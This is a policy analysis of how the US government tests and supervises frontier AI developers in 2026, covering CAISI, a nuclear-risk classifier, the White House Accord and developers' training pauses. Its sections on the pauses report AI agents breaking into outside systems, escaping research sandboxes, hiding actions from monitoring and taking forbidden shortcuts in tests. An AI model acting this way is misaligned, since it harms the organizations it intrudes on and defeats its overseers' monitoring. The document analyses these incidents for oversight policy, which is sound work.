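Doubling research productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7.2 percent a year, but productivity has probably been falling. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in 2020 that it halves about every 13 years in the United States, because finding new ideas takes more and more researchers. If that trend continued without Genesis, productivity after ten years would be 59 percent of today's level. To double today's level, the program would have to make research about 3.4 times as productive as it would otherwise have been.

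Independent reviewers, such as GAO or the National Academies, should choose results that are hard to inflate, such as a material that another laboratory has made and tested, and measure how much time and money each one took. Counting papers or patents would be a poor test, because AI makes both easier to write whether or not they contain anything new.

They would also need a comparison with similar teams that didn't get the program's help, because AI models are improving everywhere. The large number of applications makes this possible. The department turned down more than 90 percent of them, and its reviewers presumably scored some of the rejected ones almost as highly as the weakest winners. If the winners near the cutoff later reached confirmed results much faster than the applicants who just missed it, Genesis would deserve much of the credit. In future rounds, the department could strengthen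 the comparison by choosing at random among proposals of about equal quality.

A speedup in one step would overstate the gain to the whole project. Suppose simulation takes 20 percent of a project's time and a surrogate makes it 100 times faster. The whole project becomes only about 1.25 times as fast, because the other 80 percent is unchanged. Simulation would have to take slightly more than half of the original time for the same surrogate to double the project's speed. Automated experiments and usable data may therefore matter more to the program's goal than another fast emulator.

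Gil wants to double the productivity of the roughly $1 trillion that America spends on research each year, but the Office of Science pays for less than 1 percent of that. Even if every project it funds became twice as productive, the national figure would hardly change. Companies do most American research, so the goal depends on their adopting the same methods, and many already buy the same AI models without the Energy Department's help. National productivity could therefore double without Genesis causing it, or stay flat even if Genesis greatly improved the laboratories' work.

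## How the government tests and supervises private AI developers

No federal law requires a company to have a new AI model tested before releasing it. Companies submit models voluntarily, and several agencies share the testing. The national laboratories do a small part that nobody else could easily take over, because their cleared staff can judge whether a model's output contains nuclear secrets.

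| Body | Its part in supervising AI developers | Power over a developer |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Tests models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking | None; companies submit models by agreement |
| National Nuclear Security Administration and its laboratories | Test models for knowledge of nuclear weapons | None over releases |
| National Security Agency | Uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier | None; the scheme is voluntary |
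| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates policy and is designing a system for reporting incidents | None of its own |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Justice Department | Investigate companies under existing laws | Subpoenas and lawsuits; the Justice Department can also prosecute |

### The Commerce Department's testers

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. For testing, companies can give it versions of their models that have fewer safeguards. Since autumn 2026, its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

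The executive order of June 2, 2026, added a second voluntary route for frontier models. A company that takes part gives the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to other trusted partners. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) stresses that the order does not require developers to get a license or clearance. Because the benchmark used to judge models is secret, the government will share results with a developer only "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that a company may learn little about how officials judged its model and have little chance to dispute their decision.

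CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. At $250,000 a year per specialist, that would employ 40 people and leave nothing for computers. If six companies each submitted four models a year for 30 days of testing, the center would have about two models to test at any time, with 20 people for each. Each team would have a month to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control, and nobody would be left to test Chinese models.

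Testing is also becoming harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, says there is no standard way to test AI agents, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. A tester who checks only that the agent booked the right flight will miss any serious mistake it made along the way, such as using someone else's account.

Outside companies can supply some of the tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risk from AI in chemistry. This saves CAISI money. But Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, so the government would need to check that such a benchmark didn't favor Meta's models.

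CAISI has also lost two directors. The Commerce Department hired one in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

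Being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention. But Kratsios must also help American AI companies succeed, and CAISI has stopped publishing its safety research. If CAISI found a serious fault in an American model just before a profitable release, the public might never hear of it. Requiring CAISI to publish a summary of every test by a fixed date would protect against this better than a promise of independence.

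In June the House science committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, if enacted, would make it harder for a president to close the center, but it wouldn't guarantee a larger budget, because Congress provides the money in separate spending bills.

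### Testing for nuclear secrets

A developer can hire biologists and hackers to test its models, but it needs government experts with security clearances to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapon design. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting to find out whether they would reveal dangerous nuclear information.

The agency and Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to detect people seeking help with nuclear weapons. The agency couldn't show secret information to engineers without security clearances, and Anthropic wanted to protect its customers' conversations. So the agency's experts wrote a list of warning signs they could legally share, designed to distinguish weapons work from ordinary questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to instruct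 the classifier and wrote several hundred artificial conversations to test it. The experts reviewed the results, and Anthropic adjusted the instructions.

Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the classifier was about 96 percent accurate. It caught 94.8 percent of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms.

Those are good results for a first version, but the test was too small to show how the classifier would do with millions of users. If 100 of the artificial conversations were harmless, no false alarms would still be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. Suppose a million people ask innocent questions about nuclear topics and ten others are trying to build a weapon. At that rate, the classifier would flag 30,000 innocent people along with nine or ten dangerous ones. When Anthropic ran it on real conversations, it flagged some people who were only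 discussing news from the Middle East. A further AI review, which looked at related conversations together, recognized these as harmless.

If the classifier misses 5.2 percent of harmful questions at random, someone who asks ten such questions has a 41 percent chance of getting at least one past it. The classifier would also flag about nine of the ten, so it would still be useful if Anthropic closed the account after the first flag.

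The classifier monitors users and doesn't measure the model's knowledge. It also protects only models run on Anthropic's service, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier. For open-weight models, the government has to rely on the other kind of test, in which experts with security clearances question the model, ideally before the developer releases it.

The method could work for other secrets, because the agency needed to share only the warning signs. It also shows how the laboratories can help without training a frontier model.

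### The White House Accord

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, after several cases in which AI agents hacked into other organizations' systems. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign.

The accord commits companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Independent auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to work to keep their tools from hacking or entering "technical systems in unintended ways" (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties.

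On December 3 the companies met administration officials and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives as follows:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of models |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models out of systems they shouldn't enter |
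| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent committee of the board review compliance |

The companies could meet all four dates without making any model safer. The board committees are due to meet by the day the standards are due, so they may be able to check only that the documents exist. A more useful review would come six months later and look at how often the controls failed.

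Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force and used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to the commission's methods as a model for AI. But financial auditors follow legally binding standards, a public board inspects their work, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. AI auditors have no such standards or inspectors. A developer could choose a lenient auditor, limit what it sees and replace it if its findings were embarrassing.

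The accord may still have some legal effect through consumer protection law. The FTC can sue a company that misleads its customers, so a developer that advertised its compliance and then ignored its own controls would risk a lawsuit. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* also reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

### The Super Intelligence Force

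The force's three vice chairs under Clayton are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, defense under secretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, while David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on October 15. That started a 120-day period ending on February 12, 2027. By then, the task force must give Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to the Hindustan Times.

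Of the three committees, Michael's deals with incident reports, Kupor's with critical infrastructure and Ferguson's with law enforcement. Clayton and Cairncross run a separate group on the accord. The president's council of science advisers will study the risks. Sacks will lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. He is a technology investor and favored rapid exports of American AI when he was Trump's adviser, so the study would be more convincing if the council also published its evidence and any dissenting views.

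The force has no power to make rules. Its members didn't discuss any new ones at their first meeting, according to the White House account summarized in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. But they warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies can't tell from this warning how serious an incident must be before they have to report it, or how soon they must do so.

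The charter reportedly raises the stronger option of requiring developers by law to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The main argument for it is that voluntary reporting makes honest companies look worse. If two developers each have ten incidents, and one reports all ten while the other reports two, the first looks five times as dangerous. An enforced legal requirement would remove much of that disadvantage.

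Lawmakers would have to define the reporting duty narrowly. People try to get around the safeguards of popular models all the time, and reports on every attempt would make the important ones hard to find. Companies could report promptly when a model enters an outside system without permission or someone steals a model, and give monthly totals for other incidents. Congress could also prevent reports that companies file promptly from being used against them in court, as it has done for some reports of cyberattacks.

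### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5, led by Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, two senior officials under Attorney General Todd Blanche. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the October 13 memo that created it. The task force will organize criminal and civil cases involving AI, keep investigations from interfering with one another, recommend priorities, and write guidance on prosecutions and on judging companies' compliance. It will also be Clayton's main contact in the department.

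The department wants to protect American AI from foreign governments, criminal organizations and fraudsters. Its focus is mostly on people who misuse or steal the technology, and much less on developers who release something unsafe. The task force has asked prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation or file charges. Bracewell notes that prosecutors don't appear to need the task force's approval, but expects the notice requirement to slow cases and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their side.

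The new body has also absorbed a January 2026 task force whose job was to challenge state AI laws in court. If it wins those cases before Congress passes a federal law, developers will have fewer binding rules than they do now.

### What the elections change

When Democrats take over Congress in January, their committees will be able to call witnesses and demand documents from agencies and companies. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate AI companies' conduct over the past two years. The committees could ask why CAISI stopped publishing and see what the auditors found. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has already complained that the Super Intelligence Force lacks a lasting strategy authorized by Congress.

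New laws are less likely. Trump has rejected calls for more regulation and could veto a bill, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. Obernolte's bill will also expire when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first, though he could reintroduce it.

On November 30 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for a law that would require independent tests and let the government block models it considered unsafe, a power no federal agency has now. The law would also place outside evaluators inside companies, with access like that of employees. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* contrasts his proposal with a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Either law would need a much larger testing agency than CAISI,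 because the government would have to decide which models were unsafe or uncontrollable and defend the decision in court.

### The government as a customer

The government can also influence developers by deciding what to buy. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's Claude was the first of their models to run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

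In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to make its AI contracts allow any lawful use of the models. Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. It argued that AI wasn't reliable enough to choose targets without a person, and that the law didn't yet account for what AI could learn from data about ordinary people. The Pentagon answered that it had no plans to break the law, and that a private company shouldn't decide how the armed forces use what they buy.

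Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. He threatened to force the company to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, or to label it a supply-chain risk, which would restrict military contractors' use of its products. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was essential to national defense and the second implied that it was a danger. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to replace them, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk label. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It accepted all lawful uses, but said the contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and weapons that act without human control.

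Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the ban and the label, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a similar label under a different law, so Anthropic remained excluded from Pentagon contracts while that case continued.

The contract gave the Pentagon little leverage. Anthropic's sales were running at about $14 billion a year in February, so even the full $200 million was only 1.4 percent of annual sales. The label was a bigger threat because many of Anthropic's other customers also do business with the Pentagon. Competition also helped the government, since OpenAI was ready to take Anthropic's place.

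Anthropic's leverage came from the courts and from the difficulty of replacing a model that people already used for classified work. It kept its two limits but couldn't impose them on the Pentagon, which could buy from another developer. One developer's limit will hold across the armed forces only if its competitors insist on it too or Congress makes it law.

The Pentagon used its power as a buyer to remove restrictions. The government could use the same power to require tests, for example by buying only models that CAISI had examined. This wouldn't need a new law, and most large developers want federal customers. But judging by the $14 billion figure, this power has limits, because a developer that disliked the tests could afford to give up the sales.

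The dispute could also make incident reporting harder. Michael, who led the Pentagon's side of the talks with Anthropic, is now designing the system developers would use to report their failures. A company that had fought with him might hesitate to send him evidence against itself. CAISI would be a better recipient, since it doesn't buy AI for the armed forces.

### Whether the national laboratories should have a standing role

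The laboratories now help with tests when an agency or company asks. A standing role would give them permanent staff, a budget and an agreement with every major developer, and they would test each new frontier model before release.

The three weapons laboratories are the strongest candidates for this work. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia together employ more than 40,000 people, many of whom already have the security clearances that a new agency's staff would wait months or years to get. The laboratories also have computers for classified work. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its models on one of them, the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, which shows that a company can put a valuable model inside a laboratory without publishing it. The laboratories don't sell AI models, as developers do, or depend on developers for repeat business, as commercial auditors do.

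The national laboratories lack AI specialists, which is a serious objection to giving them all the testing. A weapons physicist can tell whether a model's answer about a bomb is correct, but that skill doesn't help much in finding out whether the model is hiding its abilities from testers. Detecting this takes people who know how developers train models, and companies pay them far more than a laboratory can. CAISI has the same problem, and moving the work to the laboratories in New Mexico wouldn't solve it.

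Slow contracting is easier to fix. A laboratory and a company can spend months negotiating who owns the results and who pays if something leaks, but the June order allows the government no more than 30 days with a model. If the Energy Department signed one general agreement with each developer in advance, a laboratory could start work on the day the model arrived.

The Energy Department also promotes AI, and its Genesis Mission depends on the companies' help. A laboratory director might hesitate to criticize a company that gives the laboratory's scientists free computing.

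The Energy Department's history shows the danger of having one agency both promote and regulate a technology. From 1954 its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the laboratories, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. By the early 1970s critics had persuaded Congress that promoting nuclear power was weakening the commission's safety regulation. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its safety work to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The laboratories went to another agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

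The weapons laboratories should therefore permanently test frontier models, but only for knowledge of nuclear weapons and for other dangers that require classified facts to judge. CAISI should lead the rest of the testing and hire more specialists. A tenth of what the Senate would allow for Genesis next year is about $47 million, more than four times CAISI's present budget, so the two testing programs together would cost little compared with what the government already plans to spend on AI for science.

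The laboratories should send their results to the Energy Department, CAISI and cleared members of Congress at the same time, so that officials who want Genesis to succeed could not keep a bad result to themselves.

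## How developers and governments behaved when speed and safety conflicted

No federal law requires safety tests before a release, so AI developers mostly decide for themselves when to slow down. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, citing what competitors might do. But competition didn't prevent short pauses after something had gone wrong. By the end of August, OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped parts of their work after their models broke into other organizations' systems.

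### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company originally said its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic still promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

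Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, commits the company to delay in only two situations. In one, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. (For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.) Anthropic would then hold back until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had "a significant lead". The policy doesn't define how many months would be significant.

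In the other situation, every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic would delay until its own precautions were at least as good. So it promises to be careful if it is far ahead or if its rivals are careful, but not in a close race with a careless rival, which is where the temptation to cut corners is strongest in the race models.

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up its promise to pause because of what competitors might do. OpenAI had added a similar exception to its safety policy in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

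Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update so far. In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic author who takes much of the responsibility for the change defends it. He points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but concedes that people could easily think it had committed to pausing even if others didn't, and that this was Anthropic's fault. A critic replies in the comments that the old text clearly read as unconditional, which makes the change "massive". The critic's argument is stronger, because a promise to pause matters most when rivals won't pause.

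The new policy makes it harder for Anthropic to quietly use competition as an excuse. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies continuing mainly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, it must describe those competitors and get explicit approval from its board and an oversight trust. In April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps that wording. This is much weaker than a promise to pause, and Anthropic called the April changes mostly clarifications.

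Anthropic kept some of its limits despite competition. Three days after the new policy took effect, the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms, although OpenAI was ready to take its place. That refusal put some of its sales at risk, whereas a long halt in training could threaten the whole business.

### The pauses

Most of the 2026 pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it does. The model acts many thousands of times during RL, so it has many chances to find a flaw in its test environment.

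| Developer | What stopped | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | After the July incident; announced August 18 | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Restarted August 28 | Less than six weeks |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Announced August 31 | Several weeks for the environments |
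| OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models with tools | September 20 to October 1 | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported September 28 | No end date announced |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest training run in August while smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to strengthen its research environments and its monitoring. Anthropic described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

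OpenAI also delayed its Astra model, which had no part in the July break-in, because it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had slowed one of its own models over such concerns before. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that the model had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient and began releasing the model two days later. The delay lasted a few weeks, and OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and decided when it had passed them.

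The September pause was broader, covering tool use as well as training for OpenAI's most capable models. It came after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on October 1.

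Outsiders had little chance to check that work before training resumed. OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported several flaws they had found in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

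That delay would be a serious problem in a joint pause. A competitor that had agreed to stop for as long as OpenAI did, and relied on OpenAI's announcements, would have learned of the restart 22 days late, which is twice the length of the pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, such delays can make restraint harder to sustain.

GPT-6.1 Astra differs from the other cases because OpenAI shelved it in response to tests of the model itself. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorized to do.

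### What the pauses cost

OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days. The frontier has recently advanced 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so 25 days amounts to about one point of progress. A seven-month American lead over China corresponds to roughly 8 points. The largest RL run was delayed longer. If it was idle from July 20, when OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents, until August 28, and then for another 11 days in September, it lost 50 days, or about two points.

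Even that probably overstates the loss, because smaller experiments continued in August and OpenAI could use some of the time to prepare the next runs. The pauses also didn't stop every American developer at once. An Anthropic model led the Artificial Analysis index in late November, so the country can keep its lead while one of its companies falls behind another. OpenAI's managers, though, may care more about losing ground to American rivals than about the country losing ground.

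Public rankings are too noisy to reliably show a loss of one or two points. The LiveBench gap between American and Chinese models narrowed in October, but the comparison used one of Anthropic's models, so OpenAI's pauses are an unlikely cause.

The pauses of 2026 show that a developer can stop for a few weeks without a visible effect on the US lead. They provide little evidence about the six-month pause that Aschenbrenner wants to have as an option. A pause that long would use up almost all of a seven-month lead if China kept going.

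### Whether safety work also makes better models

OpenAI's tests of Astra give some evidence that a model can become safer and more capable at the same time, whereas in most models of an AI race, safety slows a developer down. In a simulation based on the July incident, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left forbidden shortcuts within reach. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went for the shortcuts in 56 percent of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In a test of tricks for getting forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

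These are OpenAI's own tests, and they don't show that the safety training caused any of the gain in ability. Astra could have had more or better training for both safety and ability. Some safeguards clearly make models less useful. OpenAI warned customers that its monitoring would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending their own systems.

Customers also pay for agents that stay within their instructions, because a company can't safely give an agent access to its payroll or code if the agent might go beyond its task. The fault OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra would therefore have been a commercial problem even if OpenAI didn't care about catastrophes. For dangers of this kind, developers have a commercial reason to do some of the work that safety requires.

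The market rewards developers much less for preventing harm to strangers. A customer gains nothing when a developer stops another user from designing a weapon, and the extra checks may get in the customer's way. These safeguards are closer to the models' assumption that safety work only burdens a developer.

### Other reasons to stop

Legal risk, as well as concern about safety, may explain the pauses. A company whose agents enter someone else's computers could face lawsuits and possibly criminal charges. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and any that suffered damage might sue. Its legal position would have been worse if it had kept training the same models in the same environments after learning what the models had done.

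OpenAI's reputation was also at risk, because it sells agents to businesses that have to trust them. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). A planned listing gives managers reason for caution, because they have to tell investors about serious risks and another break-in just before the sale could lower the share price. But a long gap between new models could also lower the price, which gives them reason to release models quickly.

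The timing fits these explanations. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed an incident that outsiders could learn about, and both ended within weeks. The Astra delay and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence of caution, because OpenAI acted before those models had harmed anyone. Still, a company worried only about lawsuits and customers might have done the same. Clearer evidence would be a developer giving up many months of training over a danger that its customers didn't notice and its rivals ignored. No developer is known to have done that in 2026.

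### Calls to slow down together

A pause would set each rival back less if they all slowed down at the same time. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for such a simultaneous slowdown in July 2026. On July 28, Sam Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI might need to pace its development, according to Park in the trade publication Forkast.

The most prominent call to slow AI development came from Anthropic's Dario Amodei on September 12, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry. His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Slower development would give such institutions more time.

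His September plan has three steps. Developers would first let outside evaluators work inside their companies, then coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and finally seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). This is modest evidence against Anthropic's February argument, because one company acted first and its main rival promised to follow, but admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run.

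Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, noting that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Companies do sometimes slow down on their own, as Meta did, but each then chooses its own standard, and the least careful company can still determine how fast the industry moves.

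Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). At the end of September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed. Without the government's help, Amodei's second step may break antitrust law, because it requires competitors to agree to limit what they produce. His November proposal for a law that would let the government block unsafe models would partly avoid that problem.

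### Whether a slower pace fits with an American lead

Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead of China. He and Anthropic have tried to reconcile the two aims by holding China back. If tighter chip controls and less distillation widened the American lead to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic describes in *2028*, American developers could use part of that time to proceed more cautiously.

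If American developers slowed down, how long their lead lasted would depend on how much China slowed too. Suppose the lead is seven months of progress at the normal pace, and American developers cut their speed in half. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, they would catch up in 14 months. If they slowed by a quarter, they would catch up in 28 months. If they also slowed by half, the lead wouldn't shrink.

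Chinese developers would automatically slow somewhat, because they learn from American models and would have less to copy. Chip controls might slow them further, but it isn't clear how well the controls work. The two aims are therefore compatible for a while, but how long depends on numbers that nobody has measured well.

The political side is harder because China would have to accept a slower pace while the United States restricts Chinese access to chips and openly tries to stay ahead. Chinese leaders could reasonably see such a proposal as a way to preserve the American advantage. Amodei's third step needs their consent, so the policies that make an American slowdown feasible could also make a joint one harder to negotiate.

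### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Xi Jinping visited Washington days later. According to the White House, he and Trump agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to use the term "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

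China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The difference in names matters little, but the two governments have since emphasized different things.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American description of the arrangement on November 10. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel for these alerts or what would happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

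Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's broader statement that the countries should coordinate against AI's risks and keep it under human control, but it doesn't mention a military agreement.

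The presidents met, but it is less clear whether the dialogue took place, because neither Xinhua's report nor Bessent's remarks after the summit mention a separate session of experts. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the summit produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

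At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, even though the United States had tightened its chip rules three days earlier and China had threatened countermeasures. Chip controls evidently don't rule out talks about shared dangers. Talks about slowing down would require much more of both countries, and neither has said publicly that it is willing to hold them.

An incident channel could be useful even without an agreement on speed. If American agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, a prompt warning could help China shut them out and make Chinese retaliation against the United States less likely. But the warning would reveal an American failure, and Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe it. The US government can't send a prompt warning unless the developer reports the escape quickly, and no federal law yet sets a deadline for such reports.
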